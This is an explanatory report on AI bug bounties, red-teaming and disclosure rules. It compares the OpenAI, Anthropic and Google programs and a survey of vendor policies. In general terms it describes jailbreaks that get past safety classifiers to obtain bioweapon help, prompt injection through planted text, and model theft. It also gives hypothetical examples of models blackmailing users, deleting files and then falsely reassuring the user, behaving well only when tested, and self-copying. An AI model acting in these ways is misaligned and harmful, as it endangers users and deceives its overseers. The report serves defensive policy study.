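# Bug bounties, external red-teaming and disclosure rules for frontier AI safety

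## How flaw reporting works in software, and what is different about AI

Software companies rely on outsiders to find some of the errors their own staff miss. Over nearly four decades, the companies, the outsiders and a few public bodies have developed customs for reporting those errors. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have borrowed several of these customs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each pay outsiders for reports of certain flaws in their AI systems, where a flaw is any behaviour or weakness that could cause harm. Critics think these arrangements cover too little and give the companies too much control.

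### Four arrangements

A vulnerability disclosure policy is an organisation's public statement of how outsiders may test its systems and report what they find. A bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders for reports that meet published conditions. Coordinated disclosure is a procedure in which the finder tells the affected parties first, allows a limited time for a fix, and then publishes. Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. These practices can overlap, as when a researcher attacks a company's website within the rules of its disclosure policy, claims a bounty for what she finds, and agrees on a publication date with the company.

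The clearest official distinction between a disclosure policy and a bounty is in *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), an order from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to civilian federal agencies. Each agency had 180 days to publish a disclosure policy that authorised testing by the general public, not only by vetted people or US citizens. The policy also had to allow anonymous reports and promise no legal action over good-faith research. An agency could ask a finder to keep quiet only for a "reasonably time-limited response period". CISA left bounties optional. In a bounty, an organisation pays for certain types of finding and may admit everyone or only researchers it selects. CISA noted that payment can attract people who would not otherwise look, but can also bring in more poor reports.

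A disclosure policy gives general permission, while a bounty is closer to a purchase on terms the buyer sets, which can require the researcher to stay silent. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, advises suppliers against blanket non-disclosure agreements (NDAs, contracts that forbid sharing specified information). It also tells them to check that any outside bounty service they hire does not impose one.

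| | Who may test | What counts | Who gets paid | Who hears of it | When the finding may come out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | Anyone who keeps to the rules | Vulnerabilities in the systems that the policy lists | Usually nobody | The organisation first | After a limited period for a fix |
| Bug bounty | The public, or only approved researchers | Listed types of flaw, above a set bar for validity and impact | Finders whose reports qualify | The organisation, often through a bounty platform | Whenever the program's terms allow |
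| Coordinated disclosure | It grants no permission to test; it starts once someone has a finding | Any vulnerability | Nobody, unless a bounty also applies | The supplier, other affected parties, sometimes a coordinator, then the public | When a fix is ready or a deadline passes |
| Red-teaming | People the organisation authorises; in AI, often uninvited outsiders too | Whatever the exercise sets out to probe | Staff and contractors, for their time | Whoever commissioned the work | By agreement with that party; uninvited testers decide for themselves |

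The term "red-teaming" has taken on a broader meaning in AI than it has in security. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that in security, a red team is a group authorised to imitate an attack on an organisation. AI researchers use the term for a search for a much wider range of faults, and sometimes for outsiders who probe a released model without the company's consent. So when a company says that outsiders red-teamed its model, readers can't tell from that alone who chose them or what they were free to publish.

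AI companies have adopted these arrangements unevenly. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for a reporting channel at 264 firms that sell AI products. They found that 40% ran a bounty, about 16% had a disclosure policy that offered no payment, about 8% offered little more than an email address, and 36% had no public channel. The sample includes many sellers of data-science tools, which account for much of that 36%. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel.

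### From the Morris worm to the 45-day rule

The institutions for coordinated disclosure grew out of the response to the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a Cornell graduate student. On 2 November 1988, it spread through the networks that preceded today's internet by exploiting four vulnerabilities. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Gary Anthes in Communications of the ACM. Two computer scientists at DARPA, the US military's research agency, led the response and then recommended a permanent team. The Computer Emergency Response Team opened at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November. Its CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) still receives vulnerability reports and passes them to the companies that can act on them.

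For its first twelve years, the center did not publish vulnerabilities that vendors had left unfixed. Other people did, and the security community argued over whether they should. Lemos (2000), in *CERT to disclose software flaws*, described both sides. Marcus Ranum, the founder of a security company, said that publishing everything helped unskilled attackers. Elias Levy, whose firm ran a mailing list that carried such details, replied that some vendors would not fix a flaw until someone proved that attackers could exploit it. The same week, a Bulgarian researcher, Georgi Guninski, had given Microsoft 24 hours' notice before publishing a flaw in its browser.

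CERT/CC (2000) announced a compromise. From 9 October 2000, it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed, though it could move the date for active attacks or unusually serious cases. It would still withhold exploit code, the working program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, because it believed such code helps few people and harms many. Government Technology quoted Allan Paller, research director of a security institute, who objected that the "bad guys don't need 45 days".

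CERT/CC still has a 45-day rule, but other organizations set different deadlines. The security firm VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days with no extensions and rules out joining any program that prohibits publication. Under any of these deadlines, a vendor cannot postpone publication forever by doing nothing. This gives the finder some leverage, which the finder loses by signing an open-ended NDA.

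### One bug, from discovery to advisory

In January 2026 CERT/CC listed a stack-based buffer overflow in libtasn1, a small code library that other programs use to read a data format common in security certificates. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data to a reserved block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. An attacker who controls the excess may be able to crash the program or take it over. This is a very ordinary kind of bug, and a report of one normally goes through the following steps.

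A researcher notices that a malformed input crashes a program. She reduces it to the smallest input that still causes the crash and writes up the problem, its likely impact and the steps to reproduce it. Then she looks for the supplier's contact address, ideally in a standard file called security.txt on its website. If the supplier does not answer, or if many suppliers use the same code, she can turn to CERT/CC. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that its analysts try to verify the report and then decide whether to take the case. They may decline a valid report because the bug is minor or because they lack time. If they accept, they contact the supplier and plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt to do so.

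The supplier then triages reports, sorting them by validity, severity and owner. CISA suggests answering the researcher within a set time, such as two to three business days. Staff reproduce the crash, use a common scale to score its potential impact, and decide how soon to repair it.

Meanwhile the finding is under embargo, which means that those who know of it agree to say nothing in public for a limited time. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* warns that a leak becomes more likely with every added party and week, and that someone else can find the same bug. Evidence that attackers already exploit the bug is a strong reason to publish sooner.

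The developers then correct the faulty code, look for the same mistake elsewhere, and let the researcher check the fix. At the end of the embargo, the supplier publishes an advisory that names the affected versions, the cause, the severity and the fix, and credits the researcher if she agrees. The bug also receives a CVE identifier, a reference number in a public catalogue, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same bug. When CISA coordinates a case, it aims to publish at the same time as the supplier and the researcher, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. Finally, the organisations that run the software install the update. Until they do, the published information helps attackers as well as defenders.

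Flaw reporting works as well as it does in software because the same input usually produces the same crash, and a patch removes the error from a numbered version onward. It also helps that somebody owns the code and that engineers can estimate the damage largely by examining the software itself.

### What an AI flaw can be

CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy. Some AI flaws fit this definition exactly, such as one that lets an attacker copy a model's confidential parameters (the numbers that training produces, which are in effect the model itself). This is a familiar kind of security flaw, so the developer's security team will know how to handle a report of it.

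A misuse flaw lets the user get harmful help that the developer meant to withhold. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block the harmful ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past these safeguards, for example to make a model answer questions about biological weapons that it should have refused. The attacker is a customer using the product's normal interface and hasn't broken into any system.

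In an agent failure, an AI system that can act for its user does something the user did not want. For example, an attacker might send someone a calendar invitation with instructions hidden in the text, which that person's AI assistant then follows. This is a prompt injection, in which a third party plants text that makes the assistant act against its user's interests. Agents can also fail without an attacker, for instance by exceeding the permissions the user gave them.

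The remaining kind of flaw is a harmful tendency of the model itself. A dramatic example would be a model that blackmails its user to achieve some goal, and a more everyday one is a model that gives bad mental health advice. Such flaws may involve no intruder and no unauthorized access, so the usual terms of computer security don't describe them well.

These kinds of flaws overlap. A prompt injection that leaks the user's email, for example, is both an agent failure and a security breach. The rough sorting is still useful because the software procedure suits some kinds much better than others.

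### Where the software pattern stops fitting

AI flaws can be hard to reproduce because a language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt may bring a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Even a jailbreak that rarely works can pose a serious risk. If it works once in twenty attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, an attacker who tries fifty times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. (Real attackers may do worse, since a developer can suspend an account after a few suspicious tries.) A single transcript doesn't show the success rate, so it gives little indication of how serious the flaw is. Longpre and Appel argue in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that reports about model outputs should state how often the bad output appears over a set of relevant prompts, which requires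 more work from the finder than a crash report does.

It is also harder to say when an AI flaw has been fixed. Retraining the model or adjusting a classifier may make the reported prompt fail, but there is no faulty line of code to correct, and a reworded prompt may still succeed. OpenAI gives this as a reason for excluding disallowed content from its general safety bounty. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the program's rules as calling such cases "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Software suppliers also mitigate problems they cannot remove, so the contrast can be overstated. Still, if no fix is ever complete, an embargo that lasts until the fix is ready has no obvious end. Publishing the details is also harder to do safely. CERT/CC can announce a buffer overflow without releasing the exploit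 code, but a full description of a jailbreak gives readers nearly everything they need to use it.

Knowing whom to tell is also harder with AI flaws. Longpre and Appel observe that a weakness in one AI system is often present in similar systems. A bug in a shared software component such as libtasn1 also concerns every program that includes it, but one can in principle list those programs. A jailbreak may work on rival companies' separately trained models, and nobody knows which ones until somebody tries it. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the parent of CERT/CC, says in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that people who report flaws often tell a single vendor and do not check the others. If that vendor fixes its own model and the finder then publishes, the other vendors learn of the problem at the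 same time as attackers.

The largest difference may be in how severity is judged. An engineer can work out what a buffer overflow exposes. A jailbreak yields text or actions, and their danger depends on the capability gain, or uplift, which is what the flaw lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools already allow. A jailbroken answer that repeats a textbook adds almost nothing, but the same prompt might get real help with a weapon from a more capable model a year later, so a jailbreak's severity can change over time. Judging it also takes knowledge of biology or criminal practice that a software triage team seldom has.

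The four kinds of flaw raise these difficulties to different degrees. Theft of model parameters raises hardly any, and the existing processes for reporting software flaws should be able to handle it. Prompt injection raises some of them. Jailbreaks raise all of them. Harmful tendencies raise most of them, and may also involve no attacker whose gain anyone could measure. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) concludes that flaws in machine-learning models need their own disclosure process, one that keeps the ethos of the software process but is not restricted to security vulnerabilities.

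### Better bounties, or wider rights and duties

Almost everyone wants outsiders to find more flaws, but they disagree about what stands in the way. Some think bounties are a sound tool that companies use too timidly. The Effective Altruism Forum essay calls the current programs "too narrow in scope and ambition" and asks for more eligible flaws, easier entry, higher top rewards and a lower bar for reproducibility. A company could make all these changes by rewriting its own rules. Others object to the company writing the rules, because that lets it decide who may look, what counts and what the public learns. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues call company-run access programs an inadequate substitute for independent research, and they ask developers to promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. Some would add shared reporting channels, deeper access for outside evaluators,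 and audits required by law. The two approaches are compatible, and the Federation of American Scientists has urged Congress to support both bounties and legal protection. The disagreement is mainly about how much to trust a developer to run the search for its own failures, and the answer may well differ between a stolen model and a model that misbehaves unprompted.

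## Which flaws today's bounty programs accept

The June 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues for wider bounties in four steps. Some dangerous flaws slip past a developer's own tests and those of the outside firms it hires. Members of the public can find some of these flaws once the model is on sale. Rewards will lead more people to look for flaws and report them to the developer. Existing programs leave out many flaws that could do serious harm. If these claims are right, developers are missing useful reports that they could buy.

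The essay supports its claim about testing by arguing that a careful developer has dealt with the flaws it found, so any harm its models still cause presumably comes from flaws it missed. This inference is slightly too strong, because developers also release models with weaknesses they know about. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* concedes that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks and that removing them all may be infeasible, so a report of one more doesn't necessarily tell the company much. But the essay needs only the weaker claim that internal tests miss some flaws that matter, which is hard to doubt.

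Outsiders can probably find such flaws too. Many people already post jailbreaks on social media for fun. An ordinary user may also come across a problem that no tester thought to look for, such as a new kind of prompt injection that worked on her own agent. In the first year that Google paid for bugs in its generative AI products, outsiders sent it more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to change something.

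The effect of rewards is less certain, because payment also attracts poor reports, as CISA warned. The project behind curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a growing number of unreliable submissions, some of them generated with AI, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. A good report also helps only if it changes what the developer does. The essay suggests that a developer could use reports to build better safeguards, or could withdraw a model that reliably helped people make powerful weapons. It notes that Anthropic delayed the public release of its Claude Mythos model after testing its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic ran those tests itself, however, and a stranger's report might influence a developer less. The essay acknowledges that safety bounties may make a negligible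 difference, and it recommends that labs study the question.

The claim that bounty programs' coverage is "too narrow" mostly holds, but the gaps are more specific than that phrase suggests. This claim is the easiest to check because the companies publish their rules.

### OpenAI's three programs

OpenAI's oldest program, the Security Bug Bounty, covers vulnerabilities in the company's infrastructure and products, according to OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI*. The rules that OpenAI had posted on the bounty platform Bugcrowd by November 2025 put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope", unless the problem also has a directly verifiable effect on the security of a covered service. The excluded examples include jailbreaks, instructions for doing bad things, malicious code that the model writes on request, and hallucinations, such as a model pretending to reveal a secret.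 Researchers can report all of these through a separate form, but OpenAI doesn't pay for these reports. In what the rules call very limited cases, OpenAI may reward an academic paper on model safety.

The exclusion extends to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In its policy on CVE identifiers, OpenAI (2025) leaves out jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. (It also generally issues no identifier for faults on its own servers, so jailbreaks are not alone in this.)

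OpenAI raised the program's payments on 2 November 2026, to as much as $172,000 for exceptional findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Clubic describes higher base rates, bonuses for clear demonstrations and priority campaigns, but mentions no new kinds of flaw.

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for flaws that could do harm without counting as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Much of the program concerns agents. It accepts prompt injections that reliably hijack a user's agent, as well as other agent behaviour that could plausibly cause material harm. It also accepts leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade account controls, such as bans. According to the essay, such leaks mostly threaten OpenAI rather than its users. The program covers products including the Atlas browser and the coding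 agent Codex, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

The announcement is somewhat unclear about jailbreaks. One sentence puts them all out of scope, but a later passage excludes general bypasses of the content rules only if they have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as those that produce rude language or information that a search engine would easily find. OpenAI may also reward flaws outside the listed categories, case by case, if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher whose jailbreak produced something truly dangerous might hope to qualify this way. But OpenAI objects to jailbreaks because nobody can fix them one at a time, so hers would probably fail the second condition.

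OpenAI does pay for one kind of jailbreak. Its private Bio Bug Bounty rewards universal jailbreaks that defeat a fixed biosafety challenge. A universal jailbreak works reliably across many different harmful requests. When the essay appeared, the program covered only GPT-5.5 in a single product and lasted about three months, and the essay criticized both limits. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent, which resolves the complaint about duration, and extended it to GPT-5.6 and later models. It still covers only biology. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign an NDA.

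### Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's public programs exclude jailbreaks, while Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays only for jailbreaks. To qualify, a jailbreak must be universal and get past Constitutional Classifiers, the screening system that guards Anthropic's most capable models. It must also draw out detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions that only accepted participants see. Participants apply, sign an NDA, and get free access to a copy of the latest model with the same classifiers as the public version. Anthropic handles reports of ordinary security bugs through a separate disclosure channel.

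This program covers fewer subjects than its predecessors. According to the essay, Anthropic's program of August 2024 rewarded universal jailbreaks that yielded help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A week-long program in May 2025 covered only CBRN weapons, and the current rules cover only biology. Anthropic has a separate cyber program for its model Claude Fable 5, which a later section discusses. But a jailbreak that reliably produced help with chemical weapons and failed on the biological questions would fall outside the Model Safety program. The finder could report it through the public form that Anthropic opened in May 2025 for universal jailbreaks, but Anthropic did not promise to pay for those reports.

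The essay also objects that the entry rules of the two biology programs favour people who can already show relevant experience. It suggests letting newcomers earn admission by demonstrating their methods in a practice environment free of sensitive information. This seems sensible for testing safeguards in general, but it is harder to arrange for biology because newcomers must eventually see the real questions.

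Google began paying for generative AI bugs in October 2023 through a program covering abuse of its products, and launched a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. According to the essay, the new program rewards reports that a Google AI system takes a "rogue action" with a clear harmful effect on security, leaks a user's private data, or helps an attacker build a convincing phishing page. It also covers theft of a model's confidential parameters and attacks in which one user manipulates another user's assistant. SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* also lists hallucinations as excluded.

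The two accounts are probably consistent, though they seem to conflict because the essay mentions prompt injection as one cause of a rogue action that Google would pay for. A researcher who shows only that hidden text can steer a Google assistant has found a prompt injection and gets nothing. If the hidden text makes the assistant forward the victim's email to the researcher, she has found a data leak, which Google pays for whatever the technique.

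Google has also applied a rough test of capability gain. A March 2025 version of its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded potentially harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools, such as getting the answer to a harmful question when that answer was already online.

| Program, and date of the rules | Flaws accepted | Flaws excluded | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
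| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty (November 2025; higher pay from November 2026) | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and products | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model outputs with no direct security effect | The public |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Prompt injection, harmful agent actions, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls; other flaws case by case | Jailbreaks; content-rule bypasses with no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse | The public |
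| OpenAI Bio Bounty (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge, on GPT-5.6 and later models | Narrow jailbreaks, except for discretionary awards for partial success; all other subjects | Approved applicants who sign an NDA |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Universal jailbreaks that draw out detailed answers to set biological questions | Narrow jailbreaks; other subjects; technical bugs, which go to another channel | Approved applicants who sign an NDA |
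| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program (October 2025) | Rogue actions, data leaks, model theft, phishing, interference with another user's assistant | Jailbreaks, prompt injection as such, alignment issues, hallucinations | The public |

The essay recommends that every lab reward, at minimum, reports of substantial help with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, attempts to comply with obviously harmful requests even when the answer is wrong, prompt injections, agent actions that harm the user, and harmful scheming by the model. It would add hallucinations once they are rare enough that internal tests stop finding new ones. OpenAI and Google already accept many of the agent flaws. For weapons, the standing programs cover only biology, and only universal jailbreaks. None of the five programs pays solely because a model tried to comply with an obviously harmful request and gave a wrong answer. The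 fourth step of the essay's argument is therefore strongest for misuse outside biology and for the model's own harmful tendencies.

### What 264 vendors accept

These five programs belong to three of the most prominent AI companies, and most sellers of AI products have given the matter much less attention. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), the revised version of the vendor survey from the previous section, provides the best evidence on these sellers. It covers 264 companies from nine AI product categories in lists maintained by the market research firm Gartner. The researchers looked for each company's policy in security.txt files, on bounty platforms and through search engines, and found 168 policies or contact pages. Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws.

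The researchers divided the relevant passages of those 48 policies into 422 units and sorted them by theme. To check the sorting, two of them independently classified the same 100 units. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers also used archived copies to trace 205 changes to AI-related rules between 2018 and 2025.

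Piao and colleagues then sorted all 264 vendors into three groups:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** These companies address AI flaws in their policies and offer some way to report them. Nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, describe in detail what they want. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, mostly add AI products or flaw types to existing lists. The remaining eight, OpenAI among them, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.
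- **Silent (115 vendors).** These companies take reports but have not updated their own policies to address AI.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** Seven of these companies refuse AI reports outright. The other 96 have no reporting channel at all.

The labels can be misleading because most of the "restrictive" companies have not restricted anything in particular, and many may be young firms without a security process. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may also accept AI reports in practice. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has such a policy but fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. The data end in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty, so OpenAI would presumably now be grouped with Google and Anthropic.

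Microsoft and Meta had some of the more detailed policies. Microsoft said it would accept adversarial inputs that produce a repeatable but highly unexpected output, and it published a separate severity table for AI flaws. In 2023, Microsoft and Google were the first vendors to state that they accept reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies all or part of a model. Meta excluded problems that nobody can consistently reproduce. xAI, now SpaceXAI, is not one of the nine companies with detailed policies, though that alone does not show what it would accept.

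In the study, jailbreaks are in scope in 27% of the cases where a policy mentions them, harmful output in 45% and hallucinations in 17%. These percentages are not shares of vendors, and they are based on small counts.

| Flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
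| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Three acceptances of jailbreaks among 264 vendors come to about 1%, not 27%. With only 11 mentions, one company's change of mind would move the figure by nine percentage points. The study is also inconsistent in places. It gives harmful output as 45% in one passage and 42% in another, and hallucination as both 17% and 14%. The counts support 45% and 14%. (The 17% looks like one acceptance divided by six exclusions, rather than by seven mentions.)

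The order of the flaws is more informative than the exact percentages. Vendors readily accept a flaw when they can describe it as a breach of a familiar security goal, such as keeping one customer's data from another. They are less willing when the description names a technique, and least willing when it concerns what the model says. The same distinction explains Google's treatment of prompt injection. Piao and colleagues point out that the distinction makes sense if a vendor's aim is to preserve security. On this view, a leak of customer data deserves payment whether a database error or a prompt injection caused it, and AI flaws need no special policy.

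Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 public incidents involving vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such problems. The true mismatch may be smaller, because the incident database depends heavily on press coverage, which includes misinformation more often than quietly repaired security holes. The researchers recommend that vendors at least track safety problems through dedicated channels and share data with outside researchers, but they do not conclude that vendors should pay for these reports. The essay tends to infer that a bounty should cover a flaw because the flaw matters, but the survey shows that one can accept that a flaw matters without drawing that conclusion.

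### Why the labs exclude jailbreaks

OpenAI's main reason for excluding harmful answers is that there is no discrete bug to fix. It also says in its Security rules that such problems often need substantial research and a broader approach. Reducing a class of harmful answers may take months of work by people who train models, build classifiers and understand the dangerous subject, and that work doesn't start or finish with any single report. Google similarly believes that a reward program is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", according to SecurityWeek.

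Google gives further reasons in its review of the program's first year. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the user who carries it out, so its effect on other users is hard to assess. Google also pays the first person to report a bug, and it is unclear when two jailbreaks count as the same one, for example when someone rewords a known prompt and it works again. The number of variants may be infinite, so a company that paid for each one could go on paying forever.

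The volume of reports is a problem too. Almost anyone can get a chatbot to say something rude, and somebody at the company has to read each complaint about it. OpenAI's Security rules carry the warning "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT." both above and below the section on model issues, which suggests that bounty hunters had been sending in many such reports. Even a careful report can take a long time to check. Google's reviewers say that when they can't reproduce a problem, they can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the failure happens about once in a hundred tries.

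Critics have answered most of these points, some better than others. The essay argues that a flaw nobody can patch may still be worth knowing about, since the developer can use the example in later research. It also argues that a terrorist group may need only one successful attempt if the model is capable enough to help substantially. This seems right, and it weakens the point about the user's own session. That point fits an ordinary security bug, where a person who attacks only her own account has harmed nobody, but when someone gets instructions for a weapon, the likely victims are other people. Google itself acknowledges that jailbreaks have real negative effects.

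The essay's answer to the many trivial reports is weaker. It proposes that a language model grade submissions and that labs publish examples of accepted and rejected reports so that people waste less time. The examples would probably help, but the essay offers no evidence that a language model could tell a dangerous biological protocol from a plausible but useless one, and submitters would have a financial reason to fool it.

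The biology bounties run by OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence against excluding all jailbreaks, because they avoid most of the difficulties. The questions are fixed, so reviewers have a definite result to check. Requiring a universal jailbreak rules out reports that a chatbot was merely rude, and the application process limits how many people take part. Anthropic pays only for novel techniques, which gives it a rule about duplicates, though someone still has to judge what is novel. Its program also tests a particular set of classifiers, which it can revise in response to what participants find. No revision will stop every future jailbreak, but Anthropic evidently considers the information worth paying for.

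This design has drawbacks. Someone must write the questions and grade the answers for each new subject, which may be part of why the companies have stayed with biology. A jailbreak that works on only one dangerous question may earn a partial award from OpenAI or nothing. This choice is defensible because a person trying to build a weapon would probably need answers to many questions, and so would gain most from a universal jailbreak. It is less defensible where a single answer could enable much of the harm.

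In the same review, Google planned to give grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks and other excluded flaws, partly to learn how to measure their impact and recognise duplicates. A grant pays for the work rather than for each finding, so Google's spending would not rise with every new variant. Google would also choose who does the research. Together, the labs' reasons justify refusing to pay for every jailbreak, but they don't justify having no paid route for a jailbreak that gives substantial help with, say, a chemical weapon.

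### Reporting a model that schemes

A model schemes when it pursues a goal that its users or developers would reject and hides that it is doing so. The essay proposes that labs pay for evidence of harmful scheming, such as blackmail, but existing programs were not designed to address scheming.

The two biology programs don't cover scheming. Google excludes alignment issues, which would ordinarily include scheming. Its rogue actions category requires a clear harmful effect on security, so a model that quietly gave its user slanted advice would not qualify.

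OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty comes closest. According to the essay, its detailed rules list tool actions that mislead the user, in addition to a general category of potentially harmful agent actions. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files and then assures her that they are intact. She could report both the deletion and the false assurance without proving anything about the model's goals. It would be much harder to report a model that behaved well only when it detected signs of testing. That might be the more worrying discovery, but the finder could not easily show the plausible and material harm that OpenAI requires.

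Developers accept more kinds of flaws through unpaid channels than through their bounties. OpenAI has a form for reporting model behaviour, and its Security rules leave open a small chance of payment for a research paper. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, invites reports on "model safety concerns" in general. Google encourages people to report the content problems that its bounty excludes. So a person who catches a model scheming can report it to all three developers, but only OpenAI's bounty seems likely to pay her, and only if the model did something harmful.

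The programs' requirements for other flaws suggest most of what a convincing report would contain. It would identify the model, the date, the instructions the model had received and the tools it could use, and include a complete log. These details matter because, as Google found, closely related models can respond differently, and a problem can disappear and return as training changes. The report would show what the model did against its instructions and compare the log with what the model told the user. As with any flaw in a model's outputs, it would also give the rate at which the behaviour appeared.

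Even this would leave innocent explanations. Language models often say false things without any sign of a hidden aim, so a false statement alone is poor evidence of deception. The model may also have misunderstood the task, or treated the situation as fiction that the prompt invited it to continue. To separate these possibilities, the finder would need comparison runs that each change one thing, such as removing whatever the model stood to gain from the false statement or stating more plainly that the action was forbidden. If the false statements stopped when the model had nothing to gain from them, simple error would become less likely.

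Outsiders are badly placed to work out why a model lied or how to fix it. The text in which a model works through a problem before answering might show why it lied, but companies do not always let users see it. OpenAI treats outputs that reveal proprietary information about its models' reasoning as a flaw to report. Researchers therefore often have to infer a model's aims from its behaviour. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's rules also ask researchers to recommend mitigations, but outsiders probably can't suggest much that is useful when a tendency came from training they know little about.

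A different form of reward might suit such findings better. Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* (2023) suggested that labs hold open contests in which a panel of judges applies subjective criteria, or invite trusted bug hunters to test internal systems. A panel could consider an unusual case of deception that no checklist covers. But entrants would do a lot of work without knowing what the judges will accept, and the essay already criticizes OpenAI for not explaining which safety reports it accepts or why.

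The essay also mentions in a footnote that organisations could offer prizes for showing that a hypothetical risk is real, though it calls this idea very underdeveloped. For example, a prize could go to someone who shows, in a controlled environment, that a model can copy itself and keep operating on its own. Such a prize would reward evidence about what models can do, so winners wouldn't have to propose a fix.

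## What rewards buy: prices, standards of proof and results

OpenAI will pay up to $172,000 for an exceptional security bug, but no more than $7,500 for a report to its Safety Bug Bounty. Studies of ordinary software bounties suggest that rewards affect what outsiders look for, so this difference probably matters. It is harder to tell how much safety the labs get for their money. Anthropic has published detailed results from several tests of its classifiers, while the public record of OpenAI's safety program contains little more than a count of rewards and a recent average.

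### What the labs pay

OpenAI's top security reward was $20,000 until March 2025, when the company raised it to $100,000. Bonuses have since raised the maximum to $172,000, through a multiplier for high-quality reports and a five-tier loyalty scheme. Pogorelec reports that a critical vulnerability in ChatGPT, Codex or the company's API (the interface through which other software uses its models) now earns a base reward of up to $30,000, and that only exceptional findings can earn the $100,000 base. Few researchers will ever receive the maximum, but more will notice the rise in ordinary rewards. For bugs rated medium or above, the middle of the pay range is now, on average, over four times as high as before.

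Rewards for jailbreaks have also gone up. Anthropic's maximum rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 by June 2026, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal biological jailbreak to $50,000. The same essay puts Google's top AI reward at $20,000, for the most serious flaws in its most important products. OpenAI's safety program has the lowest maximum reward, as Quinn reported in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* when the program opened.

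| Program | Top reward | What the finder must show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | An exceptional critical vulnerability |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak that defeats the set biosafety challenge |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | $35,000 | A new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed answers to set biological questions |
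| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | $20,000 (June 2026) | A top-ranked flaw, such as a harmful rogue action, in a top-priority product |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | $7,500 | Plausible and material harm; for a prompt injection, success in at least half of tries |

These prices don't rank flaws by danger. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI-assisted bug finding, cautions that a bounty measures neither the full value of a vulnerability nor the cost of finding it. A lab may offer a large prize because it strongly wants that kind of report, or because it expects to pay it very rarely.

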